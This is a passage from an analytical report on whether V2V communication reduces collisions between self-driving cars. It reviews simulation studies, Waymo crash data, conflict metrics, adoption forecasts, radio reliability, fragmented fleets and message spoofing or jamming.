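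Li and colleagues tested the effect of messages between cars in 46 scenarios with 175 connected cars in total. Without messages, 21 of the 175 cars collided with a vehicle. With messages, 8 did, a reduction of 62%. This is the most direct comparison available of connected self-driving cars with and without V2V, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13.9 fewer collisions per 100 cars, and the rate without messages was 12 per 100, so messages could have prevented anywhere from about a tenth of the collisions to all of them.

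The result looks less impressive next to the original planner, which also used no messages. The table shows how many cars per 100 collided with a vehicle. The second column covers another 112 scenarios from the same benchmark.

| Software | 46 scenarios | 112 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, no messages | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| CoSel without messages from other cars | 12.0 | – |
| CoSel with messages | 4.6–5.1 | 7.0 |

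CoSel without messages did worse than the planner alone, so the 62% reduction may partly reflect how poorly a system built for V2V performs without it. Compared with the planner, the full system had roughly 30% fewer vehicle collisions in one set of scenarios and about 20% more in the other. The full system did better overall on the 112 scenarios, mostly because a roadside lidar, which is not part of V2V, helped cars avoid stationary objects.

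Another part of the study included 303 episodes in which a hazard that only a roadside sensor had reported made the planner's choice look too dangerous. In 73% of these, the car's own sensors confirmed the danger within 6 seconds, typically 1.4 seconds later than the roadside sensor. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, so an early warning could prevent some collisions. But in most cases the car would have detected the danger without the message, and a competent driver would often still have had time to brake.

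*VAST* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which a vehicle ignored the signal at a junction with poor visibility. The self-driving car collided in 39 of 50 runs with only lidar and cameras, and in 20 of 50 when it also received V2X information. V2X turned many collisions into near misses, which rose from 7 to 28, while runs with neither fell from 4 to 2. In several runs, the car slowed for a distant vehicle that V2X had reported, and then a nearer one hit it from the side. The test is more relevant to m than to a, because a self-driving car would rarely ignore a signal.

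Shared information can also make a car's perception worse. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, found cases where a car had detected an object correctly by itself but lost it or put it in the wrong place after combining its data with another vehicle's. Sometimes the combined data made the car detect an object that wasn't there. In closed-loop tests, more of these errors tended to go with more driving violations. Adding V2V could therefore raise a car's crash risk if its software relies too heavily on messages from other vehicles.

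All these simulated drivers are far worse than the self-driving cars on public roads. On one set of routes, the full CoSel system hit other vehicles 1.45 times per kilometre, compared with 2.39 times for the planner alone. Per million miles, Waymos have about one two-vehicle crash that a person would probably report to the police. The routes were deliberately dangerous, but that doesn't come close to explaining the difference. Poor drivers make many mistakes that better ones would avoid without help, so the percentage reductions may not carry over to real self-driving cars.

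Tests with real cars are only beginning. *CooperDrive* (2026) describes the practical benefits of cooperative perception for driving decisions as "largely unverified". It also reports trials in which real vehicles anticipated hazards earlier because they shared data about the objects they had detected. This suggests that the method works outside a simulator, but earlier anticipation does not show that collisions would fall.

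### Mistakes that messages could prevent

*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) sorts the mistakes behind American crashes into five groups, which help to show where V2V could make a difference. The study used more than 5,000 police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called the emergency medical services. The last column of the table applies the five groups to two self-driving cars.

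| Driver's mistake | Examples | Could V2V help two self-driving cars? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distraction, blocked view | Yes, when something blocks the view |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | Yes, by sharing speeds and plans |
| Planning | Speeding, following too closely | Only a little |
| Controlling the car | Swerving the wrong way, overcorrecting | Hardly |
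| Incapacity | Alcohol, illness, falling asleep | No, because neither car has a driver |

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 23% of the crashes to sensing errors alone and 10% to incapacity. The institute concluded that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they otherwise made the same decisions as people. Planning errors, such as speeding, contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

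The forecast of a one-third reduction now looks too low for the best self-driving cars. IIHS later found a 68% reduction for Waymos, which means they must also avoid many planning and prediction errors, and they do so without V2V.

The percentages don't show how many crashes V2V could prevent, because one crash can involve several mistakes. The sensing group also combines blocked views with distraction, which doesn't affect a computer. For two self-driving cars, V2V could therefore help mainly with blocked views and wrong predictions. The Tsinghua study of hidden road users gave every car an all-round view and found that sensors already deal with some of the blocked views. Wrong predictions may be a better target, since better sensors can't reveal another car's plans.

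### A range for a

Estimating a with V2V requires knowing a without V2V, which nobody has measured. With h set to 1, m is about 0.36 for Waymo in the IIHS crash data. If replacing the second human driver brought no further improvement, a would also be 0.36. If it reduced the risk by the same proportion as replacing the first, a would be 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. The true figure could lie outside this range, for instance if two cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

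The tests suggest that V2V could lower a by between zero and about two-thirds. The upper figure is close to the 62% reduction for CoSel when other cars' messages were switched on. The Bosch engineers found larger reductions at blocked crossings, but they used a basic emergency brake as the baseline, and most encounters don't involve a blocked view. V2V could also make matters worse, as it did in one set of CoSel scenarios, but a manufacturer that noticed this could stop using the messages.

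| Effect of V2V | a, if 0.36 without V2V | a, if 0.13 without V2V |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Reduction of one-third | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reduction of two-thirds | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The evidence therefore supports a value of a between about 0.04 and 0.36 with V2V, compared with 0.13 to 0.36 without it. A reduction of about a third is a reasonable middle guess, since that is roughly what V2V would achieve in the German crashes if it solved only late detection, and what CoSel achieved against the original planner in its better set of scenarios. Both results are weak evidence even though they agree, because one comes from crashes between human drivers, the other comes from a simulated car that drives badly, and both assume near-perfect radio.

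## At what share of traffic the gains appear

People who disagree about V2V also disagree about how common self-driving cars must become before roads get safer. Waymo's crash record suggests that collisions start to fall with the first car. But Waymo's cars are a tiny share of traffic, and the evidence on higher shares comes almost entirely from simulations, which conflict. On a simulated motorway in Granada, near misses fell with each increase in the share of automated vehicles. In a simulated district of Madrid, they were most common when 40% or 100% of vehicles were automated.

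### How a simulation counts conflicts

A traffic simulator moves every vehicle forward in small steps, often a tenth of a second long, using formulas for how vehicles follow one another and change lanes. It saves each vehicle's path. Researchers then usually load the paths into the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a program from the US Federal Highway Administration, as *Optimizing Autonomous Taxi Deployment for Safety at Skewed Intersections* describes. At each step, SSAM projects every vehicle forward at its present speed and course. If two vehicles would overlap within a set time, normally 1.5 seconds, it records a conflict and labels it as rear-end, lane-change or crossing.

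Post-encroachment time, a second measure, suits junctions better. It is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026) divides the road into 3-metre cells and counts a crossing conflict when two vehicles travelling in clearly different directions use the same cell less than 2 seconds apart.

That study also divides some of its counts by the total time vehicles spend in the area, because more vehicles produce more conflicts however well they drive. Without an adjustment for the number of vehicles, the effect of adding cars can be mistaken for an effect of mixing human-driven and self-driving ones. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025), four connected self-driving cars using a standard planning method had a collision rate of 11%, which rose to 29%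 when four human-driven cars joined them. But four vehicles form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so the rate per pair fell from 1.8% to 1.0%.

### Assumed gaps and reaction times

The Granada study shows how much depends on what researchers put in. Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, simulated 20 kilometres of motorway with cars at different levels of automation. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, and a Level 4 car is self-driving in the sense used here. These are some of the settings for passenger cars:

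| Setting | Human driver | Level 4 car |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Time gap to the car ahead | 1.2 s | 0.6 s |
| May change lanes into an unsafe gap | Yes | No |
| Time to collision that counts as a conflict when this car is behind | 1.5 s | 0.75 s |

Suppose a human driver and a Level 4 car each follow another car at 30 m/s, and the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s². When the human driver starts to brake, they are 36 metres back and closing at 3.2 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 11 seconds. When the Level 4 car starts to brake, it is only 18 metres back but closing at just 0.4 m/s, so its time to collision is 45 seconds. SSAM's time-to-collision threshold for counting a conflict is also half as long for the Level 4 car. With these settings, conflicts would very likely fall.

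The lower limit allows for a computer's faster reactions, but the choice of limit can greatly change the measured reduction in conflicts. El-Hansali and colleagues used 1.5 seconds for every vehicle on a six-lane motorway and found only 8.6% fewer conflicts when all of them were Level 4, according to the review by Miqdady and colleagues. The Granada motorway had 94% fewer with the lower limit. The models also differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

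Less visible settings also have large effects. The simulated cars on the Granada motorway follow Gipps' model, which limits each car to a speed from which it could stop if the car ahead braked. Each car has to estimate how hard that braking would be. Conflicts rose by about a third when the researchers made Level 4 cars underestimate the braking, and fell by 21% to 24% when the cars overestimated it. The researchers chose overestimation for the main study because they expected early automated cars to be cautious.

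Real automated cars don't necessarily drive like this. Rajia, Naka and colleagues (2025), in *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic Environment*, found that automated cars in recordings by Waymo and Lyft typically kept larger gaps than human drivers. Lyu and colleagues criticise the common practice of borrowing or assuming simulation parameters, because mismatched inputs may then cause part of the difference between human-driven and automated cars. CEDR's *D3.1 Impacts of connected and automated vehicles State of the art* points out that some simulators also still use formulas for human driving to model automated cars.

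### Results from 0% to 100%

The older simulations mostly found large benefits. *Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019) added its own control software to a standard simulator. *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Virdi, Grzybowska and colleagues, 2019) assumed ideal cooperation between cars at several kinds of junction. *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2020) used the same control method on a road network around Geelong, Australia. The review in the Granada study also summarises work by Morando and colleagues, who left out communication, and by Guériau and Dusparic, who included it.

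Three more recent studies simulated city traffic. *Driving Automation Systems Penetration and Traffic Safety* (Antonakaki, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) covered the Madrid district. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) covered a junction whose traffic lights learn to adapt to the mix of cars. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) covered a network of 14 junctions, some with lights and some where self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go.

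In the table, percentages with a sign are changes from all-human traffic.

| Study | Road | Driving model | V2V modelled? | Outcome counted | Low share | Middle share | Full or highest share | Worse at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadoulis and colleagues | Motorway | Standard simulator, own control software | In name | Conflicts | −12% to −47% at 25% | −50% to −80% at 50% | −90% to −94% | No |
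| Morando and colleagues | Traffic lights; roundabout | Standard simulator | No | Conflicts | – | −20%; −29% at 50% | −65%; −64% | – |
| Virdi and colleagues | Four kinds of junction | Standard simulator, own control software | Ideal cooperation | Conflicts | Varies by junction | – | −48% to −100% at 90% | Late gains at traffic lights |
| Guériau and Dusparic | Motorway, main road, city | Standard simulator, Levels 2 and 4 | Yes | Conflicts | +30% | – | −50% to −80% at high shares | Yes |
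| Sinha and colleagues | Motorway with junctions | As Virdi | As Virdi | Conflicts with a human driver behind, per human-driven car | Falling | Lowest at 60% | Zero by definition | No, but rises after 60% |
| Miqdady and colleagues | Motorway | Gipps, Levels 1 to 4 | Yes | Conflicts | −19% at 25% (all levels) | −49% at 50% | −94% | No |
| Antonakaki and colleagues | City district | Standard simulator, assertive cars | In name | Conflicts | Most zero-second conflicts at 10% | Peak at 40% | Second peak | Yes |
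| Rajia and colleagues | Cars following each other | Fitted to Waymo and Lyft recordings | No | Estimated crash risk | – | – | −34% and −66% at 75% | – |
| Sekar and Nezamoddini | One junction with lights | Following formula with shorter gaps | No, ideal roadside link | Safety violations | −9% at 20% | −13% at 40% | −2% | No |
| Fan | 14 junctions | Learned stop-or-go decisions | No | Vehicles that collided | 1.5–3.1% at 20% | 0.7–3.4% at 40% | 0.6–1.1% at 80% | In some layouts |

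Comparing Morando's results with Virdi's does not isolate the effect of communication, because the roads, gaps and conflict limits also differ. None of these studies reports a run of the same traffic with V2V switched off. *Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems* describes a newer simulation in which cars used cellular V2X and conflicts fell as the automated share rose from 0% to 60%. That simulation does not isolate the effect either, because automation and communication increased together.

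Papadoulis and colleagues found that conflicts fell by 50% to 80% when half the cars were automated, more than the roughly 46% the straight-line model predicts. The fixed-rate pair model comes close to their results at all shares if encounters between an automated car and a human-driven one produce only about a tenth as many conflicts as encounters between two human-driven cars. This implies that one automated car in a pair is nearly enough to prevent a conflict, so messages between two automated cars would prevent few more.

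The junction studies of 2025 are harder to interpret. In Sekar and Nezamoddini's study, violations, a measure based on red-light running, short times to collision and hard braking, fell from 5,540 in all-human traffic to 4,817 when 40% of cars were automated, then rose to 5,417 when all were. The pair model reproduces these figures to within about 3% if h is 1, m is 0.74 and a is 0.98. Two automated cars would then be almost as prone to violations as two human drivers. The researchers suggest that too much coordination might cause unexpected group behaviour. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the standard deviation between the 20 runs at a 40% share was 1,570, about twice the fall in violations.

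Fan counted simulated collisions rather than conflicts, which avoids the problem of choosing a limit. But at a 20% share, at least 0.9% of vehicles collided in every setting, in runs lasting under 17 minutes. At the human rate in the IIHS data, the chance of a police-reported crash on a ten-mile trip is about 0.004%. The simulated vehicles crash so much more often than real ones that only the direction of change might apply to real roads. The study also has no runs at 0% or 100%, so it can't show whether the first self-driving cars made collisions more or less common.

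In *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles' Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, a Carnegie Mellon University project report, Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024) describe an attempt to replace such assumptions with real incident rates. They set out to estimate how often connected self-driving cars have incidents and how these are spread across a city, but found little reliable data, so they built a simulator in which users enter the rates themselves. The report gives no crash rates by share of traffic. They conclude that safety effects are hard to predict and may not carry over from one road layout to another.

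### Why some simulations get worse first

Guériau and Dusparic's 30% rise in conflicts at low adoption is the strongest evidence that self-driving cars make roads less safe at first. For the pair model to produce that rise at a 20% share, encounters between self-driving and human-driven cars would need about twice the conflict rate of encounters between human drivers, and at a 7% share, more than three times. Waymo's crash record points to about a third of the human rate, so either real cars behave very differently from the simulated ones or something besides pairing caused the rise. Guériau and Dusparic also found that congestion affected conflicts more than the share of automated cars did.

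In the Madrid study, the researchers attribute the trouble to differences in driving style, with human drivers surprised by cautious cars that follow the rules. This is plausible for real traffic but doesn't explain their simulation well. Simulated human drivers follow fixed formulas and can't be surprised, and the researchers gave automated passenger cars the more aggressive of two driving profiles. Only automated heavy vehicles, such as lorries, were especially cautious.

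The peak at 100% is also doubtful. Antonakaki and colleagues say they lowered the conflict limit to 0.5 seconds for automated cars, yet most of the conflicts they report at full automation had times to collision between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, which that limit would have excluded. The peak may therefore consist mainly of automated cars following each other closely. The result at 10% is more worrying because it involves times to collision of zero, meaning that two vehicles already overlap, though some overlaps may be flaws in how the simulator handles turns. Fixed values of h, m and a also can't produce this curve, because they allow only one turning point and the curve has two peaks.

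In both heavier and lighter traffic, collisions in Fan's study rose in two of the five junction layouts as the share of self-driving cars went from 20% to 40%, and fell in the other three. In the layout with the most junctions without lights, the collision rate dropped by 58%, although the lower chance of two human drivers meeting could by itself explain a drop of at most 44%. A self-driving car that stops at such a junction also stops the human drivers queuing behind it, so it can prevent encounters between human drivers. Fan also trained the cars separately for each setting, so they may have driven better in some than in others.

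In the study by Sinha and colleagues, the rate at which a human driver got into a conflict with the vehicle ahead fell until 60% of cars were automated and then rose, so the rise came late instead of early. The researchers left out conflicts in which an automated car was behind, because they had no suitable threshold for them. If each type of encounter carried a fixed risk, the rate would change in a straight line as the automated share grew, so the risk per encounter must have changed with the mix. But the total number of conflicts counted probably kept falling. Between the 60% and 90% shares, three-quarters of the remaining human-driven cars disappear, so the rate for each one would have to quadruple to keep the total from falling.

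As the automated share rose, human drivers' conflicts came closer to being collisions, but the difference in speed in simulated collisions became smaller. A count of conflicts does not show either change. Sinha and colleagues write that potential collisions, their own measure, are "not an accurate indicator of crashes", partly because the count depends on a limit that the analyst chooses.

### Why the Granada gain is so large

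Miqdady and colleagues associate their 18.9% reduction with a 5% share of highly automated cars. If 5% of vehicles never had a conflict, pairing could remove at most

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

of them. The figure of 5% counts only the Level 3 cars, however. Another 10% of the fleet was Level 1 and 10% was Level 2, and there were no Level 4 cars at all. If all 25% were perfect, the most that pairing could remove would be 43.75%, so the result isn't impossible. It is also imprecise. Given the variation between the 15 runs of each fleet, the true fall in the simulation could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

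In the study, mixed traffic had about 610 fewer conflicts per simulated hour than all-human traffic. Around a quarter of the improvement came from Level 3 cars, which hardly ever had a conflict with the vehicle ahead. Slightly more came from Level 1 and 2 cars. The remaining half came from human drivers, who also had fewer conflicts with the vehicle ahead.

V2V can't have contributed much. Full V2V was in 65% of Level 3 cars, or about 3% of this fleet, so both vehicles had it in only one encounter in a thousand. Cooperative cruise control was in 15% of vehicles, so both had it in about 2% of encounters.

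The same breakdown gives rates for each type of encounter, calculated here with the all-human rate set to 1:

| Human-driven share | All conflicts | Human behind human | Human behind Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 or 4 behind human | Level 3 or 4 behind Level 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.07 | Too few |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
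| 20% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The third column shows the rate h, which the simple pair model holds constant. Here h falls by more than half before human drivers become a small minority. Much of the benefit on this motorway therefore comes from human drivers having fewer conflicts with each other.

Calmer traffic is the obvious explanation, but the study's evidence for it is mixed. Automated cars in the simulation keep closer to the speed limit, and the more advanced ones make room for others to change lanes, so one such car might stop a wave of braking before it reaches the cars behind. However, accelerations became noticeably smoother only when Level 3 and 4 cars made up more than half of traffic, and h had already fallen a long way by then. Perhaps a few automated cars prevent the rare, sharp braking that causes conflicts without changing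 typical driving much.

Other traffic models disagree about whether automated cars calm traffic. *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026) found that a measure of traffic oscillations was 19% lower in all-automated traffic than in all-human traffic, although traffic flow first became slightly more variable as the automated share rose. In the earlier evidence, traffic became calmer at a 5% share in *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay*, but stop-and-go waves grew stronger in the models by Lyu and colleagues. If real fleets behave like the cars in those models, the human drivers around them may not get the benefit seen in Granada.

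The last two columns matter most for V2V. A highly automated car had about as few conflicts behind a human driver, with whom it could not exchange messages, as behind another highly automated car. The numbers are small, and the cars may have followed each other more closely when both were automated. Still, nearly all of the reduction in conflicts seems to come from how quickly and cautiously the following car drives, with no visible extra gain from communication.

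### Where traffic is now

Waymo accounts for about 0.01% of American car trips. If its cars were spread evenly through traffic, one encounter in 100 million would be between two self-driving cars. Any effect of communication between them on national collision totals is far too small to see.

Shares are much higher where the cars operate, such as the 0.13% of miles in and around San Francisco in 2024. Waymo has grown quickly since, with about 220 million driverless miles in the 18 months to June 2026, compared with about 50 million in the three and a half years before. Suppose that its mileage around San Francisco is now five times the 2024 level, and that all of it is in districts with a tenth of the area's traffic. Its share there would then be

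0.13% × 5 × 10 = 6.5%

This example is only illustrative, but it shows how a few districts could be decades ahead of the country. It also shows why averages understate how often self-driving cars meet. If they make up 1% of a city's traffic and mix evenly with other cars, one encounter in 10,000 is between two of them. If they are all concentrated in a tenth of that traffic, the figure is one in 1,000. The clustering measure c is then still only about 0.09, well below the 0.31 that would have removed the threshold in the earlier unfavourable example.

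Long-range forecasts vary too widely to be much help. Antonakaki and colleagues cite estimates that fully self-driving cars could have between 10% and 71% of the market by 2050. These figures may refer to new cars sold rather than cars on the road. If sales rose steadily from almost nothing to 71%, and 6% of the fleet was replaced each year, self-driving cars would make up about 46% of the fleet by 2050. Their share of traffic could be higher, because some may be taxis, which cover more miles than private cars.

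The table applies the crash-record estimate for Waymo (m = 0.36) to these shares. It assumes that a is also 0.36 without V2V, and that V2V cuts it by a third.

| Self-driving share of traffic | Encounters between two self-driving cars | Fewer collisions between vehicles, without V2V | Further reduction from V2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (United States now) | 0.000001% | 0.01% | None visible |
| 6.5% (illustrative district) | 0.4% | 8% | 0.05 points |
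| 10% (low forecast) | 1% | 12% | 0.1 points |
| 46% (high forecast, if it means sales) | 21% | 45% | 2.5 points |
| 71% (high forecast, if it means traffic) | 50% | 59% | 6 points |

On these assumptions, self-driving cars might within a few years reach 8% of traffic in a busy district, enough to prevent a tenth of collisions between vehicles. V2V among self-driving cars would prevent one more collision in a hundred only once they reached 29% of traffic. The 75% to 90% share of connected vehicles that Wang and colleagues found necessary for hidden road users exceeds the highest forecast for self-driving cars in 2050, so reaching it by then would require radios in human-driven cars too.

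## Whether the benefit would survive on real roads

The estimate that V2V might cut the collision rate between two self-driving cars (a) by about a third comes from studies that assume near-perfect radio, cars that can all interpret each other's messages, and no false messages. Real roads would meet these conditions only in part. How much that matters depends mainly on whether self-driving cars use messages to add to the safety margin their sensors give them or to replace some of it.

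### Lost and late messages

A radio signal weakens with distance, and faster if a building or lorry is in the way. Messages also interfere with each other when two cars transmit at the same time on the same part of the channel, which happens more often as more cars have radios.

The technology works very well when there is little radio traffic and a clear line of sight. *VALISENS* (2025) reports a range of more than a kilometre and an average delay of 3 milliseconds on a test site in Dresden. Range also depends on the antenna. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) reports a reliable range of about 175 metres for a roadside unit with built-in antennas and about 300 metres for one with external antennas.

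Delivering messages is harder at crowded junctions. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, simulated a city junction where every car sent ten messages a second by cellular V2X. About 95% of messages arrived when the path was clear and there were up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, but with 40 or more, only about 85% arrived even at close range. When buildings blocked the path, delivery stayed below 90% at every distance, even in light traffic. The messages that arrived took 52 milliseconds on average, and 95% of them took less than 100, so the problem was loss rather than delay. The simulated radios never resent lost messages, so the results are somewhat pessimistic.

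The poor delivery around buildings is a problem for V2V because messages should help most at blind corners. The Bosch simulations of blocked crossings assumed that every message within 56 metres arrived. But a car doesn't need every message to learn that another car is coming. If only half get through and each loss is independent, at least one of five will arrive 97% of the time. At ten messages a second, sending five takes half a second.

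However, losses are often correlated. A car with cellular V2X reserves a slot on the channel and reuses it for several messages, so two cars that pick the same slot may keep blocking each other's messages. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) calls the resulting period without updates a "wireless blind spot". If a car brakes at 8 m/s² during a blind spot, it will be 1 metre short of its expected position after half a second and 4 metres short after one second.

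Message delivery could get worse as more cars carry radios. A 20 MHz channel reaches its theoretical limit at about 250 devices, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021), while congested traffic can put several hundred within range of each other. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, simulated messages from traffic lights to connected cars. The share of messages delivered fell from 61% when 10% of cars were connected to 26% when 90% were. The benefit of V2V grows with the square of the share of equipped cars, so the channel could become least reliable just as that benefit becomes significant.

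Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, found a much more favourable result. They used drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and 8,000 at junctions, and gave every vehicle a simulated Wi-Fi-type radio. Nearly 100% of messages arrived on the motorways and 94% to 100% at the junctions. Even at the busiest moment, transmissions took up only 8% of the channel's time.

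One reason for the difference is that cars following the European rules send fewer messages, five or six a second on motorways and about three at junctions. Another is that each motorway recording covered only about 420 metres of road, so cars further away could not add interference. If equally dense traffic stretched for a kilometre in both directions, all within radio range, the 8% would become nearly 40%. Delivery over longer distances also looks worse than the headline figure. Beyond 200 metres, the average time between messages received from the same car rose from under 0.2 seconds to between 0.8 and 1 second, which suggests that most of the messages in between were lost.

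Field tests could settle some of these questions. U.S. DOT ran tests in 2021 and 2022, and Yılmaz (2025), in *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance*, found that simulated packet losses broadly matched those measured in the tests, which gives some support to simulation. The department's test programme also covers blocked signals, loss of satellite positioning and radios from different makers, but its *LTE-V2X Analysis* still lists the summary of observations as forthcoming.

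Engineers can reduce crowding on the channel. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026) describes a rule under which a car drops some of its messages when it uses too much of a busy channel. The limit depends on each message's priority, so an emergency warning can still go out. Cars can also send only the information that others need. According to *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (2026), this allows one channel to serve more cars, though it can't prevent losses caused by distance.

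### When messages stop

A car also has to cope when messages fail. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Old information.** Messages arrive late or not at all, and the receiving car can tell from the time of the last one.
- **Wrong information.** Messages arrive on time but don't match the road, for example because a car reports the wrong position.
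- **No information.** A vehicle without a radio never sends anything.

Of the three failures, only old information gives the car a clear signal to fall back on its sensors. If messages are sent every 100 milliseconds and take 50 milliseconds to arrive, the latest information is at least 550 milliseconds old after five losses in a row, and a car with a half-second age limit would stop relying on it. The other two failures give no such signal, so a self-driving car must never treat silence as proof that the road is clear.

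Falling back on sensors when messages stop is easy if the car has kept enough room. At 108 km/h, with equal brakes, the earlier arithmetic gives a required gap of 9 metres with sensors alone and 3 metres with radio. A car following at 9 metres therefore loses only some extra margin when messages stop, but one following at 3 metres must widen the gap by 6 metres, which takes about 3.5 seconds if it slows gently at 1 m/s². If the car ahead brakes hard in that time, the two may collide, although at a fairly low relative speed.

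### Fleets that do not talk to each other

V2V also does nothing for two self-driving cars that can't understand each other. Suppose that self-driving cars belong to fleets with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, that the fleets mix evenly, and that cars communicate only within their own fleet. The fraction of encounters between self-driving cars that V2V covers is then

s₁² + s₂² + …

With three equal fleets, this is 3 × (1/3)², or one-third. In the unfavourable example with h = 1 and m = 1.2, suppose that a is 0.1 within a fleet and 0.8 between fleets. The average is

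a = (1/3 × 0.1) + (2/3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.57

and the break-even share rises from 31% to 48%. The table gives the result for other divisions.

| Fleets | Encounters covered by V2V | Average a | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.10 | 31% |
| One with 80%, two with 10% each | 66% | 0.34 | 38% |
| Two equal | 50% | 0.45 | 42% |
| Three equal | 33% | 0.57 | 48% |
| Ten equal | 10% | 0.73 | 60% |

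The benefit therefore shrinks less when one fleet dominates than when several fleets are equal in size. Only local shares matter, so none of the benefit would be lost if three companies each operated alone in a different city.

If m is below h, as Waymo's record suggests, there is no break-even share for fragmentation to raise, so fragmentation only makes V2V less useful. In the earlier projection, V2V prevented an extra 2.5% of collisions when self-driving cars made up 46% of traffic. With three equal fleets, the extra reduction falls to about 0.8%.

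Companies could avoid much of the loss without sharing their planning software. If fleets exchanged basic status messages and this lowered the rate between them from 0.8 to 0.45, the break-even share with three equal fleets would fall from 48% to 38%.

Standards for such messages already exist. Abrar and colleagues describe the American ones, in which SAE J2735 defines the messages, IEEE 1609.2 their security, and SAE J3161 how cellular radios send them. ETSI publishes similar standards for Europe. Cars from two makers that follow the same standards and use the same type of radio should be able to read each other's status messages. The bigger obstacles are the split between Wi-Fi and cellular radios and the lack of any requirement in America and Europe to install either.

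Standardising how cars share their plans is harder than standardising how they share their positions, because rival companies would also have to agree on who gives way. Otherwise, two cars could each receive the other's intended path correctly and still both be programmed to go first.

### False messages and jamming

A common standard also lets anyone with a suitable radio try to send messages. The main defence is the digital signature, which under IEEE 1609.2 lets the receiver check that the sender has permission to send that type of message and that nobody has altered the message. The signature can't show that the contents are true, so a car with a faulty positioning system would send a false position with a valid signature.

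A receiving car can check a message against its own sensors, but not when the reported car is out of sight, which is when the message would be most useful. Another defence is to limit what a message can make the car do. In the Bosch design, V2X could trigger only gentle braking, so a false message would slow the car but not cause an emergency stop. This limit also reduces the benefit of true messages.

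Signatures will have to change, because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge the current ones. American national security systems are due to move to quantum-resistant methods by 2035, and cars sold now may stay on the road for nearly 15 years. Abrar and colleagues examined three replacement signatures and found that two were too large for the current radio format, one of them by only 14 bytes. The third, Falcon-512, fits but takes up 40% of the channel's width each time a car transmits. With 20 vehicles per kilometre, it cut the share of messages delivered from 95% to 80%. Better protection against forgery could therefore mean more lost messages, unless engineers also change the message format or the way cars share the channel.

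An attacker can also block true messages by flooding radios with junk. Bello and colleagues simulated this along a road in South Carolina, where connected cars relied on messages from traffic lights to know when to stop. They varied the share of connected cars and how cautious or aggressive the human drivers were, and compared each attack with a matching run without one. When messages stopped, the cars either made a controlled stop or kept driving on their own sensors.

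| Measure | Effect of attack if cars stop | Effect of attack if cars keep driving | Effect of aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars running red lights | +12%, possibly chance | +68% | Slight increase |
| Crossing conflicts | −22% | −3%, possibly chance | Moderate increase |
| Share of rear-end situations that were critical | −2.7 points | −3.1 points | 18 times the level with cautious drivers |
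| Hard braking | +18%, borderline | +16%, possibly chance | 13 times the level with cautious drivers |

Human drivers' temperament affected rear-end risk and hard braking far more than the attack did. This fits the earlier finding that encounters with people account for most of the total. The multiples probably exaggerate the differences between real places, because each run gave every human driver the same temperament and the most aggressive drivers often ignored other cars' right of way.

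Red-light running, by contrast, depended on how many messages got through, regardless of whether an attacker or ordinary crowding blocked the rest. Going from few connected cars to many increased it several times as much as the attack did. The fall in rear-end risk during an attack is misleading, since queues cleared partly because cars ran red lights.

The cars that kept driving ran red lights because the simulation left them unable to see the signal. A real self-driving car has cameras and should usually notice a red light without help. The study is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would do to a car like Waymo's, though it gives a good reason not to design a car that relies on messages for information it could see for itself.

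### Faults that many cars share

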